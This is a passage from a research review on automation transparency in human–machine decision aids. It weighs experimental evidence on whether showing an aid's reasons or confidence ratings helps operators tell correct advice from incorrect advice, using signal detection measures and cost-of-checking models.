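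Experimenters could vary the order of missions to test whether operators give more weight to the aid's reasons than to its record. After the aid makes two errors in a row, an operator who relies on its record should become more likely to reject the next recommendation, even if it is correct. If she relies on the reasons, recent errors should have little effect on whether she accepts advice she can find no fault with. The proposed explanation therefore predicts that high transparency will weaken the effect of recent errors on the next decision. If transparency just made operators more likely to agree with the aid in general, it could reduce disuse but leave much of that effect in place.

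## Better discrimination or more agreement

People who can see an aid's reasons may reject less of its correct advice simply because reasons make any advice more persuasive. In the vehicle task, a participant in a hurry could take the green borders on the graph as proof and agree without checking. She would then reject correct advice less often, but she would also accept wrong advice more often.

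Psychologists call this kind of reliance automation bias. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* quotes Mosier and Skitka, who define it as using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

### Two ways to halve disuse

Suppose an operator who sees no reasons accepts 70 per cent of an aid's correct advice and 40 per cent of its incorrect advice. When she sees the reasons, she accepts 85 per cent of the correct advice, which halves her disuse from 30 to 15 per cent. She might still accept only 40 per cent of the incorrect advice if she has become better at telling good advice from bad, but she will accept about 60 per cent of it if she has only become more willing to agree.

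| | No reasons | Better discrimination | More agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate (H)** | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Misuse rate (F)** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| **Response bias (c)** | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.64 |
| **Accuracy with a 65 per cent reliable aid** | 66.5% | 76% | 69% |

The operator's accuracy rises whether the reasons help her tell correct advice from incorrect or only make her agree more often. Out of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time, the operator who agrees more often makes about ten more right decisions when the advice is correct and seven fewer when it is incorrect. The same shift would raise her accuracy with any aid that is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Experimenters therefore can't rule out persuasion by showing that people rejected correct advice less often, or even that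 they made better decisions.

With this aid, however, agreeing more often can't raise an operator's accuracy above about 69 per cent if her d′ stays at 0.78. If she accepts all the aid's advice, her accuracy falls back to 65 per cent. To reach 76 per cent, she has to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Two experiments with an 80 per cent reliable aid

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* compared the low and high transparency displays in two experiments with the vehicle task. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants completed 50 missions with each display and another 50 in which they chose the display.

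The results of the first experiment, with 73 students, look like persuasion. Participants rejected 12 per cent of the correct advice with low transparency and 8 per cent with high transparency. Sensitivity did not change detectably, but the criterion c went from −0.30 to −0.48, a clear shift towards agreement. Participants also rejected slightly less of the incorrect advice with high transparency, although this difference could easily have been due to chance.

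The experimenters suspected that two features of the design had weakened the display's benefit. First, participants had six seconds to study the weights and environmental factors before each recommendation. Someone who has already noticed rain on a vehicle's route gains less from a graph showing whether the Recommender factored it in. Second, the experimenters mixed the two displays at random, which may have kept participants from developing a consistent way to use either one.

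The second experiment had 88 new students, no preview, and a separate block of missions for each display. High transparency again raised the hit rate without changing correct rejections, and this time participants also made correct decisions faster.

The evidence on sensitivity was less clear. A test across all three conditions, including the one in which participants chose their display, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the experimenters did not then compare low with high transparency directly. When they later pooled the experiment with others, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that comparison lay above zero, which supports a gain in sensitivity.

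Practice seems to affect how much high transparency helps. In the first block of missions, participants were no more sensitive with high transparency than with low. In the last block, those with the high transparency display were about 0.6 standard deviations more sensitive than those with the low transparency one. A display that persuaded people by looking authoritative would probably do so from the start, but people may need time to learn to check advice against a graph. Each comparison involved only about 58 people, half with each display, so neither is precise.

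The experimenters also mention unpublished data in which people who were better at controlling their attention benefited more from high transparency. This too suggests that getting the benefit takes some effort.

### The results of six experiments together

Because these results were weaker than their earlier ones, the experimenters pooled them with four previous experiments that compared low with high transparency in the same or a very similar task. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed for real differences between experiments.

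On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, and shifted participants towards agreement. It did not reliably change how often they rejected incorrect advice. Participants also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload, and rated trust and usability higher.

All four earlier experiments had found greater sensitivity with high transparency. In one of the group's studies, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft varied the time pressure on participants. According to later accounts, participants discriminated better when they saw more of the reasons, mostly because they accepted more correct advice, but transparency did not protect them from the harmful effects of time pressure.

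The pooled analysis is better evidence than any one of these experiments, but it covers one research group's work with students on one kind of task. It also estimates the effect on correct advice more precisely than the effect on incorrect advice. In the 2025 experiments, each participant received 40 correct recommendations and 10 incorrect ones with each display, so chance would typically move a participant's correct rejection rate by about 14 percentage points and the hit rate by about 5. Averaging over many participants reduces this noise, but a small change in correct rejections could still go undetected.

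### How sensitivity can rise while correct rejections stay flat

People can become better at telling good advice from bad without rejecting more of the bad. This is because d′ depends on the gap between the hit rate and the misuse rate, and that gap can widen when only the hit rate rises. In the table above, the operator who discriminates better accepts more correct advice than before and the same amount of incorrect advice.

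Because z(F) = −d′/2 − c, F stays the same if c falls by half as much as d′ rises. In the example, d′ rises by 0.51 and c falls by 0.26.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result. Among participants who saw no confidence ratings, higher transparency raised the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.91 but barely changed the correct rejection rate, which went from 0.72 to 0.73. Average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and average c fell from −0.23 to −0.40.

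The fall in c follows from the other results. If people accept more correct advice and the same amount of incorrect advice, d′ rises and c falls by definition, whatever the reason. The bias towards agreement reported in the pooled analysis is therefore not separate evidence that people were persuaded to lower their standards.

Signal detection theory allows two explanations of such a result. In the first, the display makes correct advice seem sounder but does not change how incorrect advice seems or the cut-off for accepting advice. The value of c falls only because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which has moved. In the second, the display separates the curves on both sides, which should help people reject bad advice, but it also makes them more inclined to accept any advice, and the two effects on bad advice cancel out. In the 2024 data, the same rise in d′ with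 no change in c would have raised correct rejections by about six percentage points, a gain that greater agreement offset if the second explanation is right.

We cannot tell from H and F which account is right, because both predict the same rates, but we can use them to test whether persuasion alone is enough. If the participants in 2024 had only lowered their cut-off until their hit rate rose from 0.85 to 0.91, their correct rejection rate would have fallen from 0.72 to about 0.61. A drop of 11 points would have been hard to miss with 25 incorrect recommendations per participant for each display. Since the correct rejection rate was actually 0.73, the display must have done more than make participants more likely to agree.

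Seeing the Recommender's full reasoning still did not help participants much with its mistakes. During practice, without advice, the same participants chose the right vehicle in 84 per cent of missions. If they had ignored the Recommender and done equally well whenever it was wrong, they would have rejected 84 per cent of its bad advice. When shown its full reasoning, they rejected 73 per cent. The comparison is rough because the missions in which the Recommender erred may have been harder than average, but it suggests that bad advice still led some participants to miss answers they could have worked out for themselves.

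An unchanged average could also result from opposite effects that cancel out. A missing rain symbol may alert one participant to an error she would have overlooked, while the labels and borders reassure another who would otherwise have redone the sums. If these cases are about equally common, the correct rejection rate will not change even though the display has affected many decisions. Experimenters could test whether some participants' correct rejection rates rose and others' fell by more than chance would produce.

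### When reasons make judgement worse

*Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021) found a worse outcome. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that when transparency was higher, participants in that study were more inclined to agree with the aid, rejected incorrect advice less often and were less able to tell correct advice from incorrect (lower sensitivity).

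A general shift towards agreement would leave d′ unchanged, so for d′ to fall, the extra information must have made incorrect advice more convincing relative to correct advice. This could happen if people investigate an odd-looking recommendation when it comes without reasons, but not when an explanation makes it seem reasonable. The results don't establish this mechanism, but they do show that adding reasons can impair discrimination.

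The pooled analysis cannot have included Bhaskara's experiment, because all four of the earlier experiments in it found higher sensitivity. Shayne Loft, who worked on the pooled analysis, also worked with Bhaskara. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as a difference in the task, but the average describes results from one family of displays. A different display could produce Bhaskara's result instead.

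Broader reviews have not settled whether transparency improves discrimination or only increases agreement. The meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it also found that transparency significantly increased people's dependence on automation. When an aid is usually right, depending on it more can itself make people more accurate, so these results do not show that people judged individual recommendations better.

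Sargent, Walters and Wickens covered both normal operation and automation failures. A display that only makes people agree more with the automation should help them when it works and harm them when it fails, so separate results for the two situations are more informative than one average.

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies, however, did not find that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not rule out a benefit, especially if some displays help and others harm, but it is a reason not to assume that the large average benefit in the other meta-analysis will appear wherever an aid shows its reasons.

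### Trust without agreement

Reasons that increase people's trust in an aid don't always make them agree with it more. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants who saw an explanation rated their trust in the aid at an average of 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.03 for those who saw none. But they followed 88 per cent of its recommendations, hardly more than the 86 per cent the others followed.

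The explanation also did not change how often participants followed the aid when it was wrong. Across both groups, they accepted 71 per cent of the incorrect advice. These results are evidence against the idea that explanations automatically persuade people, but they also give little reason to think that explanations help people catch errors.

The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues is harder to interpret. Extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. A supporter of showing reasons could argue that this is how they should work, since people use them to judge the advice. A sceptic could argue that the information made people more likely to accept the advice, which would also happen only when there was a recommendation.

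The results also suggested that participants examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. The information improved decisions in the condition where people seemed to examine it less, which fits the sceptic's view better. But a person who already has a recommendation may need to look at only a few items to confirm it, so examining the information less does not necessarily mean using it worse.

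### What the pattern implies for less reliable aids

In the vehicle task, visible reasons reliably lead people to accept more correct advice, but not to reject more incorrect advice. This helps operators prone to disuse, who can accept more correct advice without, on average, accepting much more incorrect advice. But it weakens the claim that disuse falls because operators check the aid's reasoning for faults. If they compared the graph with the map thoroughly, they should catch more of the aid's mistakes. They may instead be using the graph mainly to correct their own sums.

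Most of the aids in these experiments were right 75 to 80 per cent of the time, so the experiments provide limited evidence about aids with poor records. Participants in the 2024 experiment and the first 2025 experiment rejected only 12 to 15 per cent of correct advice even with the low transparency display, so there was little disuse to reduce. Theories of monitoring predict that operators check an aid more closely when they expect it to err. If so, showing an aid's reasons could also help operators catch its mistakes more when the aid is less accurate.

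*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which compared aids that were 65 and 90 per cent reliable, gives this prediction some support. With the high transparency display, participants rejected 76 per cent of the weaker aid's incorrect advice and 65 per cent of the stronger one's. With the medium display, the two rates did not differ significantly. However, the full analysis found no overall effect of transparency on correct rejections and no significant interaction between transparency and reliability, so it did not establish that seeing more reasons helped people catch the weaker aid's mistakes. The experimenters did not report d′ or c.

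In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues used an even less reliable aid, which was wrong in three out of eight missions. Participants still performed better as transparency increased. Persuading people to agree with the aid more often helps less when it is wrong this often. With this aid, the shift towards agreement that halved the operator's disuse in the earlier example would raise her accuracy by only about two percentage points.

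## Confidence ratings and warnings compared with reasons

Reasons can help an operator because they differ from one recommendation to the next. A confidence rating also differs between recommendations, and it is much quicker to read. If an operator rejects correct advice because she can't tell which recommendations to trust, showing her how likely each one is to be correct might be a simpler remedy than giving reasons.

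### What a rating leaves out

Suppose the Recommender labels half its recommendations "highly confident" and is right in 90 per cent of those. It labels the other half "somewhat confident" and is right in 60 per cent. Out of 100 recommendations:

| | Advice correct | Advice incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly confident** | 45 | 5 |
| **Somewhat confident** | 30 | 20 |

The labels are informative, since 80 per cent of the incorrect recommendations are labelled somewhat confident, compared with 40 per cent of the correct ones. But somewhat confident advice is still right more often than wrong, so an operator with no other evidence should accept all the advice, whatever its label, and would then be right 75 times. If she rejected all the somewhat confident advice, she would be right only 65 times and her disuse rate would be 40 per cent.

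To do better than 75, she has to separate the 30 correct recommendations in the bottom row from the 20 incorrect ones, but all 50 have the same label. A low rating may prompt her to check a recommendation, but unlike the high transparency display, it doesn't give her any of the aid's reasons to evaluate.

### Ratings and reasons in the same experiment

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used these labels and percentages in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Of their 131 participants, 67 saw a rating beside each recommendation and 64 did not. All participants used both the low and high transparency displays, and those who saw ratings learned in training that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The experimenters expected people to examine the Recommender's reasons more closely when the rating was low, so that high transparency would be especially useful on those missions.

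Higher transparency raised participants' hit rate and sensitivity (d′) whether or not they saw confidence ratings. The ratings had no overall effect on any measure, including decision time, workload and trust. They also did not make transparency more useful. If anything, high transparency raised the hit rate slightly more among participants who saw no ratings, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

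Participants did pay attention to the ratings. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they accepted less of its correct advice and rejected more of its incorrect advice. They also took longer to reach correct decisions and rated their workload higher. Their response bias (c) moved clearly away from agreement, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The experimenters suggest that, because the two ratings were equally common, extra caution after the lower rating roughly cancelled out extra agreement after the higher one.

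Participants may have used the ratings well even though their sensitivity was the same at both. A rational operator would lower her cut-off for accepting highly confident advice and raise it for the rest, without getting better at telling correct from incorrect advice within either group. It is more disappointing that participants spent extra time and effort on the low-rated missions without judging them better, even when they could see the Recommender's full reasoning. The lower rating raised workload more with high transparency than with low, which might mean that people were examining the reasons. But transparency did not significantly change the effect of the ratings on acceptance, rejection or sensitivity.

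These participants relied more on the recommendations that were more likely to be correct, but their overall accuracy did not detectably improve. This complicates the case for calibrating trust trial by trial, which helps only if it changes enough decisions for the better.

### Ratings that should change the decision

Some confidence ratings justify rejecting advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

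Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out a difference that may explain why these ratings helped and theirs did not. The icing aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Rejecting low-confidence advice was therefore right three times out of four, and some pilots reported always doing so. This rule reduces misuse, but it also means rejecting the quarter of low-confidence advice that is correct.

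Finer ratings don't necessarily help more. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments, the 93 per cent reliable aid gave a number with its verdict on each image of coloured dots, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. Under the aid's statistical model, a rating of x meant odds of e³ˣ to 1 in favour of its verdict, so a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1, while 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1.

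The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 in the first experiment with ratings and by 0.55 in the experiment without them, a negligible difference. According to Bartlett and McCarley's models, perfect use of the ratings in the first experiment would have given a d′ about 0.3 higher than perfect use of the verdicts alone. But participants' d′ was 0.75 lower than even perfect use of the verdicts would have given. Their main problem was giving too little weight to an excellent aid, and the ratings did not correct this.

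In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a visual display. Performance was similar with all of them and still well below the best possible, which suggests that the unexplained scale was not the main problem.

A confidence rating may also add little if it reflects something the operator can already see. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tied the confidence of the ship-steering aid Caskade to each scenario's difficulty. Scenarios were harder when turning left and turning right would leave similar distances between the ships.

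| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 75–80% | 100% |
| **Moderate** | 70–74% | 73% |
| **Difficult** | 65–69% | 59% |

The ratings rose and fell with Caskade's accuracy but greatly understated how much it varied. Even the difficult recommendations were right more often than wrong, so the ratings alone gave no reason to reject any of them.

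Students who saw the ratings accepted 76 per cent of the correct turn recommendations, compared with 75 per cent for those who didn't. Students who saw the ratings also accepted more of the incorrect recommendations, 61 per cent compared with 51 per cent, but this difference was not significant. The ratings had no detectable effect on trust or on how safely the ships passed. With 28 students in each group and only eight incorrect recommendations, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on how often students accepted incorrect advice.

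Across both groups, students accepted 81 per cent of Caskade's advice in easy scenarios and 64 per cent in difficult ones. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg had expected the opposite, because people need more help with hard problems. They suggest that students learned from feedback that Caskade erred more in difficult scenarios, and so trusted it less there. If so, many students had already learned roughly what the ratings were meant to show.

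### Inaccurate and detailed ratings

People often follow confidence ratings without noticing that the ratings are wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60 per cent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for a third.

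In the first experiment, with 126 participants, the overconfident system led to more misuse than the accurately rated one (41 per cent compared with 28), and the underconfident system led to more disuse (83 per cent compared with 73). These disuse figures cannot be compared with the others in this report, because Li and colleagues counted disuse whenever a participant did not switch to the system's correct answer, which may include people who had already given that answer.

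Seeing answers from the system with accurate confidence ratings raised participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for each of the other two systems. Only a little over a quarter of the participants shown inaccurate ratings recognised how the ratings were wrong. The ratings influenced people, but because every participant saw them, the experiment can't show whether accurate ratings are better than none.

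More detailed ratings can also make people agree with a decision aid more without making them more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a large language model's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no ratings. The other groups saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its argument, or each word, with uncertain words highlighted in red.

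Participants who saw word-level ratings agreed with the model 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw none. They agreed with more of its correct answers (89 per cent compared with 83), but also with more of its wrong ones (57 per cent compared with 52). None of the three kinds of rating significantly changed how often participants gave the right answer.

Participants who saw ratings for each step didn't agree with the model more often, but they were less likely to open the links it provided or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge the answer's reliability from the display. That would be a problem if the ratings were poor, and the researchers note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. The experiment can't isolate the effect of how detailed the ratings were, because each kind used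 a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design.

### Warnings and instructions

A designer could warn operators when they trust an aid too much or too little, instead of rating individual recommendations. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* tested such warnings in the vehicle task. Participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the advice or increase the benefit of transparency.

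The high transparency display gave participants something to check, but telling them to be careful was apparently not enough to make them use the display better. The instruction was also the same whatever the Recommender had got wrong, so it could not direct them to a missing symbol or a wrong amount.

Other researchers have had more success with warnings, though on a different measure, trust calibration. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada proposed a method for finding and correcting poor calibration. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a 2020 experiment by the same researchers in which every type of cue tested improved calibration compared with no cue. But a person's trust can be better calibrated overall while they still accept the wrong recommendations.

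A warning about an aid's confidence ratings can also make people distrust its advice. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, another 126 people learned beforehand whether the system's confidence ratings were too high, too low or accurate, and received feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those whose system gave inaccurate ratings now recognised the problem.

With the overconfident system, misuse fell from 41 to 32 per cent, but disuse rose from 73 to 80 per cent, and participants' accuracy did not improve significantly. With the underconfident system, disuse did not fall significantly, even though participants knew the system was right more often than its ratings implied. Both groups trusted the system's answers less than participants in the first experiment had, although it was just as accurate. They seem to have taken the faulty ratings as a sign that the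 advice was faulty too.

General instruction about how an aid works may do more. In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, students knew that Caskade considered the collision regulations, which favour right turns. They accepted 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study with a version of Caskade that ignored the regulations. They also accepted less of the incorrect advice, 68 per cent compared with 85 per cent.

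This looks like better discrimination, and a sensible explanation is that a student who knows Caskade takes the regulations into account can infer that there are strong grounds for its recommendation to turn left. A general fact about the aid can thus give her a reason to accept a particular recommendation.

But the comparison is between separate studies, and the researchers changed Caskade's formula and the scoring as well as the instructions. Students may have accepted more advice because they found the new Caskade's advice more sensible. The change in misuse is especially uncertain because only four recommendations in the new experiment were wrong. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg also contradict themselves on safety, reporting larger distances between ships than in the earlier study when they discuss this experiment but reporting no difference in their general discussion.

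### When a rating should help

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that an operator who checks an aid's reasons finds a fault in 80 per cent of incorrect recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones. The table shows her accuracy with two aids that each give high and low confidence ratings equally often. The first, like the Recommender, is right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the rating. The second, like the icing aid, is right 25 or 89 per cent of the time. For simplicity, both aids choose between two options.

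| How she decides | Right 60 or 90% of the time | Right 25 or 89% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts everything** | 75% | 57% |
| **Makes the best use of ratings alone** | 75% | 82% |
| **Checks the reasons, without ratings** | 87.5% | 86% |
| **Makes the best use of both** | 88% | 86% |

Ratings alone help only with the second aid, because the second aid is the only one whose low-rated advice is more likely to be wrong than right. When an operator can check the reasons, ratings barely improve accuracy with either aid. So even if participants in the vehicle task had used the ratings perfectly, the benefit might have been too small to detect.

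Ratings could still save her time. With the first aid, she needs to check only the low-rated half of the advice, since highly rated advice is slightly more likely to be right than wrong even when she finds a fault in it. Time matters more to an operator who has other work to do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest this as a reason why some studies have found that people respond better to alarms with several levels of likelihood than to simple on-off alarms. Participants in those studies had a second task. (The evidence is mixed, however, and Bartlett and McCarley list one of the same studies among those that found no such benefit.)

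The ratings save time safely only if they are accurate. Suppose the first decision aid's "highly confident" advice is right only 80 per cent of the time. An operator who believes the label and skips the check will be right on 80 per cent of those recommendations, whereas she would have been right on 88 per cent if she had checked.

A confidence rating can be accurate on average without being useful. An aid that is right 75 per cent of the time could display "75 per cent" beside every recommendation. This rating would be perfectly calibrated, but an operator who already knew the aid's reliability would learn nothing from it.

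A rating is therefore most useful when it reflects something that affects the aid's accuracy and that the operator can't see. For instance, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg mention that rough seas or imperfect sensor readings could make a real collision-avoidance system misjudge a ship's path. If the system can measure the noise in its sensors, its rating could warn the operator of a problem she couldn't otherwise detect.

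Ratings are much less useful for errors that the aid can't detect, such as the rain that the Recommender missed. In the experiment, most missions with such errors had low ratings only because the experimenters, who knew which advice was wrong, assigned the ratings. A real aid might give the same wrong advice a high rating, though its reasons could still reveal the error.

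## Whether operators check the reasons they are shown

When the Recommender misses some rain, operators will notice the mistake only if they compare its graph with the map. This comparison takes effort and usually just confirms that the advice was right, so showing the reasons helps only as far as operators think the reasons are worth checking.

### The value and cost of a check

Gegoff and colleagues and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* both draw on the theories of monitoring mentioned earlier, which John Senders, Neville Moray and Christopher Wickens developed. According to these theories, people look more often at information they expect to be useful and think about it more carefully. They have to rely on their expectations because they can't know what a display will show until they look at it.

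A cost can be added to the earlier worked example. As before, r is the aid's reliability, and f and g are the shares of wrong and correct recommendations in which the operator finds a fault. Let V be how much better a right decision is than a wrong one, and k the cost of a check in the same units, whether in time, effort or money. If she would otherwise accept the advice, a check is worth making when:

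V × [f(1 − r) − gr] > k

The table gives the highest cost at which a check is worthwhile, as a percentage of V. The imperfect check finds a fault in 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones.

| Aid's reliability | Imperfect check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| **65%** | 21.5% | 35% |
| **75%** | 12.5% | 25% |
| **80%** | 8% | 20% |
| **90%** | 0% | 10% |
| **95%** | 0% | 5% |

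The average benefit of even a perfect check is no more than the aid's error rate multiplied by the loss from following wrong advice. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a twentieth of that loss, checking isn't worthwhile when the aid is wrong less than one time in 20.

This is why people can be expected to check a reliable aid less, and it may explain why transparency did not reduce the extra misuse of the 90 per cent reliable Recommender. A clearer display makes checking easier and more accurate only if the operator looks at it.

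### Economy and neglect

An operator who accepts bad advice without checking it has made a mistake, but she has neglected her job only if the check was worth making, given what she knew. Moray uses "complacency" for monitoring too little, "scepticism" for monitoring too much, and "eutactic" for monitoring about as much as one should.

Students in the vehicle experiments had little money to gain from a check. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, they could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars over 150 missions. If the bonus rose evenly with the number of correct decisions, each one was worth 20 cents. With an 80 per cent reliable Recommender, the imperfect check in the table would have been worth 1.6 cents per mission. The students may have cared about doing well for its own sake, but skipping some checks would be hard to call unreasonable.

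The same behaviour could be reckless where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. Suppose it does ten times as much, and count each rejection of a correct recommendation as one unit of harm. In every 100 recommendations from a 90 per cent reliable aid, the imperfect check catches 8 wrong ones and leads the operator to reject 9 correct ones. She avoids 80 units of harm and causes 9, so each check prevents a net 0.7 units on average. An operator who skipped an easy check here would be neglecting her job, even though her aid was just as reliable as before.

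Experimenters can change the circumstances and see whether people check more or less, even though they can't observe the time and effort a check takes someone or what she expects to gain from it.

### When people choose to see the reasons

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, students chose between the low and high transparency displays on 50 missions. The experimenters reasoned that someone who asks for the reasons must value them, and so should read them closely and reject more bad advice.

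In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 after the six-second preview and then chose a display. In the second, they began each mission with low transparency and could switch to high with a click. Participants in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask for the extra information, so the experimenters made sure it did not clutter the screen or take time to load.

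Even so, students chose high transparency on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Of the 161 students in the two experiments, 33 never chose it and 16 chose it every time.

Students chose the high-transparency display more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions on which they chose it and 3.9 to the others. Rating the difficulty just before choosing may have prompted them to choose on that basis. But students gave no ratings in the second experiment, and 63 per cent of those who used the high-transparency display at least once said afterwards that they had chosen it according to difficulty.

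The theory partly implies this, since a student who expects to get her own sums wrong has more to gain from seeing the Recommender's. But the value of checking also depends on how likely the Recommender is to be wrong, and a mission that is hard for a student isn't necessarily one the Recommender gets wrong.

When students could choose the display, they accepted more correct advice than when they had only the low display, but they did not reject detectably more incorrect advice. Their sensitivity was no better than with either fixed display.

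The students may have misjudged how much effort the high display would take. In the second experiment, they made correct decisions faster when they had to use it than when they had to use the low display. Some who left it closed to save effort may therefore have made more work for themselves. They could hardly have known this at the start, because the time saving was detectable only in the last block of missions. The experimenters hesitate to conclude that students chose the high display too rarely, partly because the students seem to have kept it for harder missions.

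In an earlier experiment they describe, participants asked for the extra information on 68 per cent of trials. They were about as accurate as participants who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and they decided faster.

The argument for visible reasons depends on people asking for reasons more often when an aid is less reliable. The experimenters expect this, but they tested only an aid that was 80 per cent reliable. Schuler's meta-analysis of alarms suggests that they are right, since people checked more when the automation performed worse.

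### Paying for a check

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose vehicles with the help of an imperfect aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each use of the calculator cost them money. The experimenters also varied how much money depended on each decision.

When more money was at stake, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the incorrect advice, and reported a higher workload. These results fit the theory, in which a larger V justifies a check that takes more effort.

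Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate, but higher stakes no longer slowed them. The experimenters count this as a benefit. If reading the reasons does the same job as the calculator, also using the calculator is a waste.

Some participants may have bought fewer checks because the reasons reassured them, not because they had compared the reasons with the evidence. Counting calculator use can't show which happened. It also can't show that transparency made people check less overall, because reading the display is itself a way of checking.

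Higher stakes did not make people ask for more reasons in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which manipulated risk in the same way. Students chose the high display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters doubt that students felt too little was at risk, since the same kind of incentive had worked before. Perhaps students saw the display as help with difficult sums rather than as a way to check the advice, in which case they would have had no reason to want it more on high-risk missions.

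### When someone asks whether the information is right

Gegoff and colleagues measured checking more directly in their 2025 experiment. After choosing a vehicle, participants who had seen the medium or high display had three seconds to say whether its information was accurate. Each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

Participants judged the information correctly on 94 per cent of missions without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. The difference was statistically significant but small, at less than one mission in 60. The researchers take it as a sign that people scrutinise information less when they also have advice.

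The more striking result is how high both figures are. The information was wrong on about a third of missions, so someone who always called it accurate would have scored about 67 per cent. Most participants must have been looking for errors and finding them, even when they had a recommendation to rely on.

Participants may have looked because they knew they would be asked about the information. They had up to 60 seconds per mission, and they learned after each one whether they had judged the information correctly. In the 2024 experiment, where nobody asked about the information and the limit was 25 seconds, participants rejected only 73 per cent of bad advice. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people can detect the Recommender's errors quite well when that is explicitly part of their job. Experimenters could test this by giving two groups the same display and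 time limit and asking only one group about the information.

The experiment also shows that more information can take less time and effort to use. Participants with the high display took an average of 15.7 seconds over correct decisions, compared with 19.9 for those with the medium display, and rated their workload lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged the information, so the high display seems to have made the job easier without making people check less carefully.

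### Attention, time pressure and other tasks

People can also look at reasons and fail to use them. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants worked on the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency improved the accuracy of advice use only among participants with higher attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions.

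There are at least two possible explanations for this. People with poor attention control may find the display tiring and stop reading it (a higher k in the formula), or they may read it and overlook the missing symbol (a lower f). Making the reasons less tiring to read would help in the first case. In the second, a designer might do better to put each symbol on the graph next to its counterpart on the map.

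When an operator is busy, checking the reasons takes time from other tasks. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that transparency did not remove the harm that a second task does to people's use of advice in an experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023). The experiment on time pressure by Tatasciore and Loft had a similar result. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* interprets both results as signs that participants did not make the best use of the reasons.

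That inference is open to question. Someone doing two tasks may be right to spend less time on the reasons, just as Schuler's participants were right to let their accuracy on images slip to keep up with a tracking task. Reasons can also be useful without reducing the effect of a second task. Suppose a second task lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent with a low transparency display and from 95 to 85 per cent with a high transparency one. The second task lowers accuracy by ten points with either display, but higher transparency raises accuracy by five points with or without the second task.

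### Detours for a convoy

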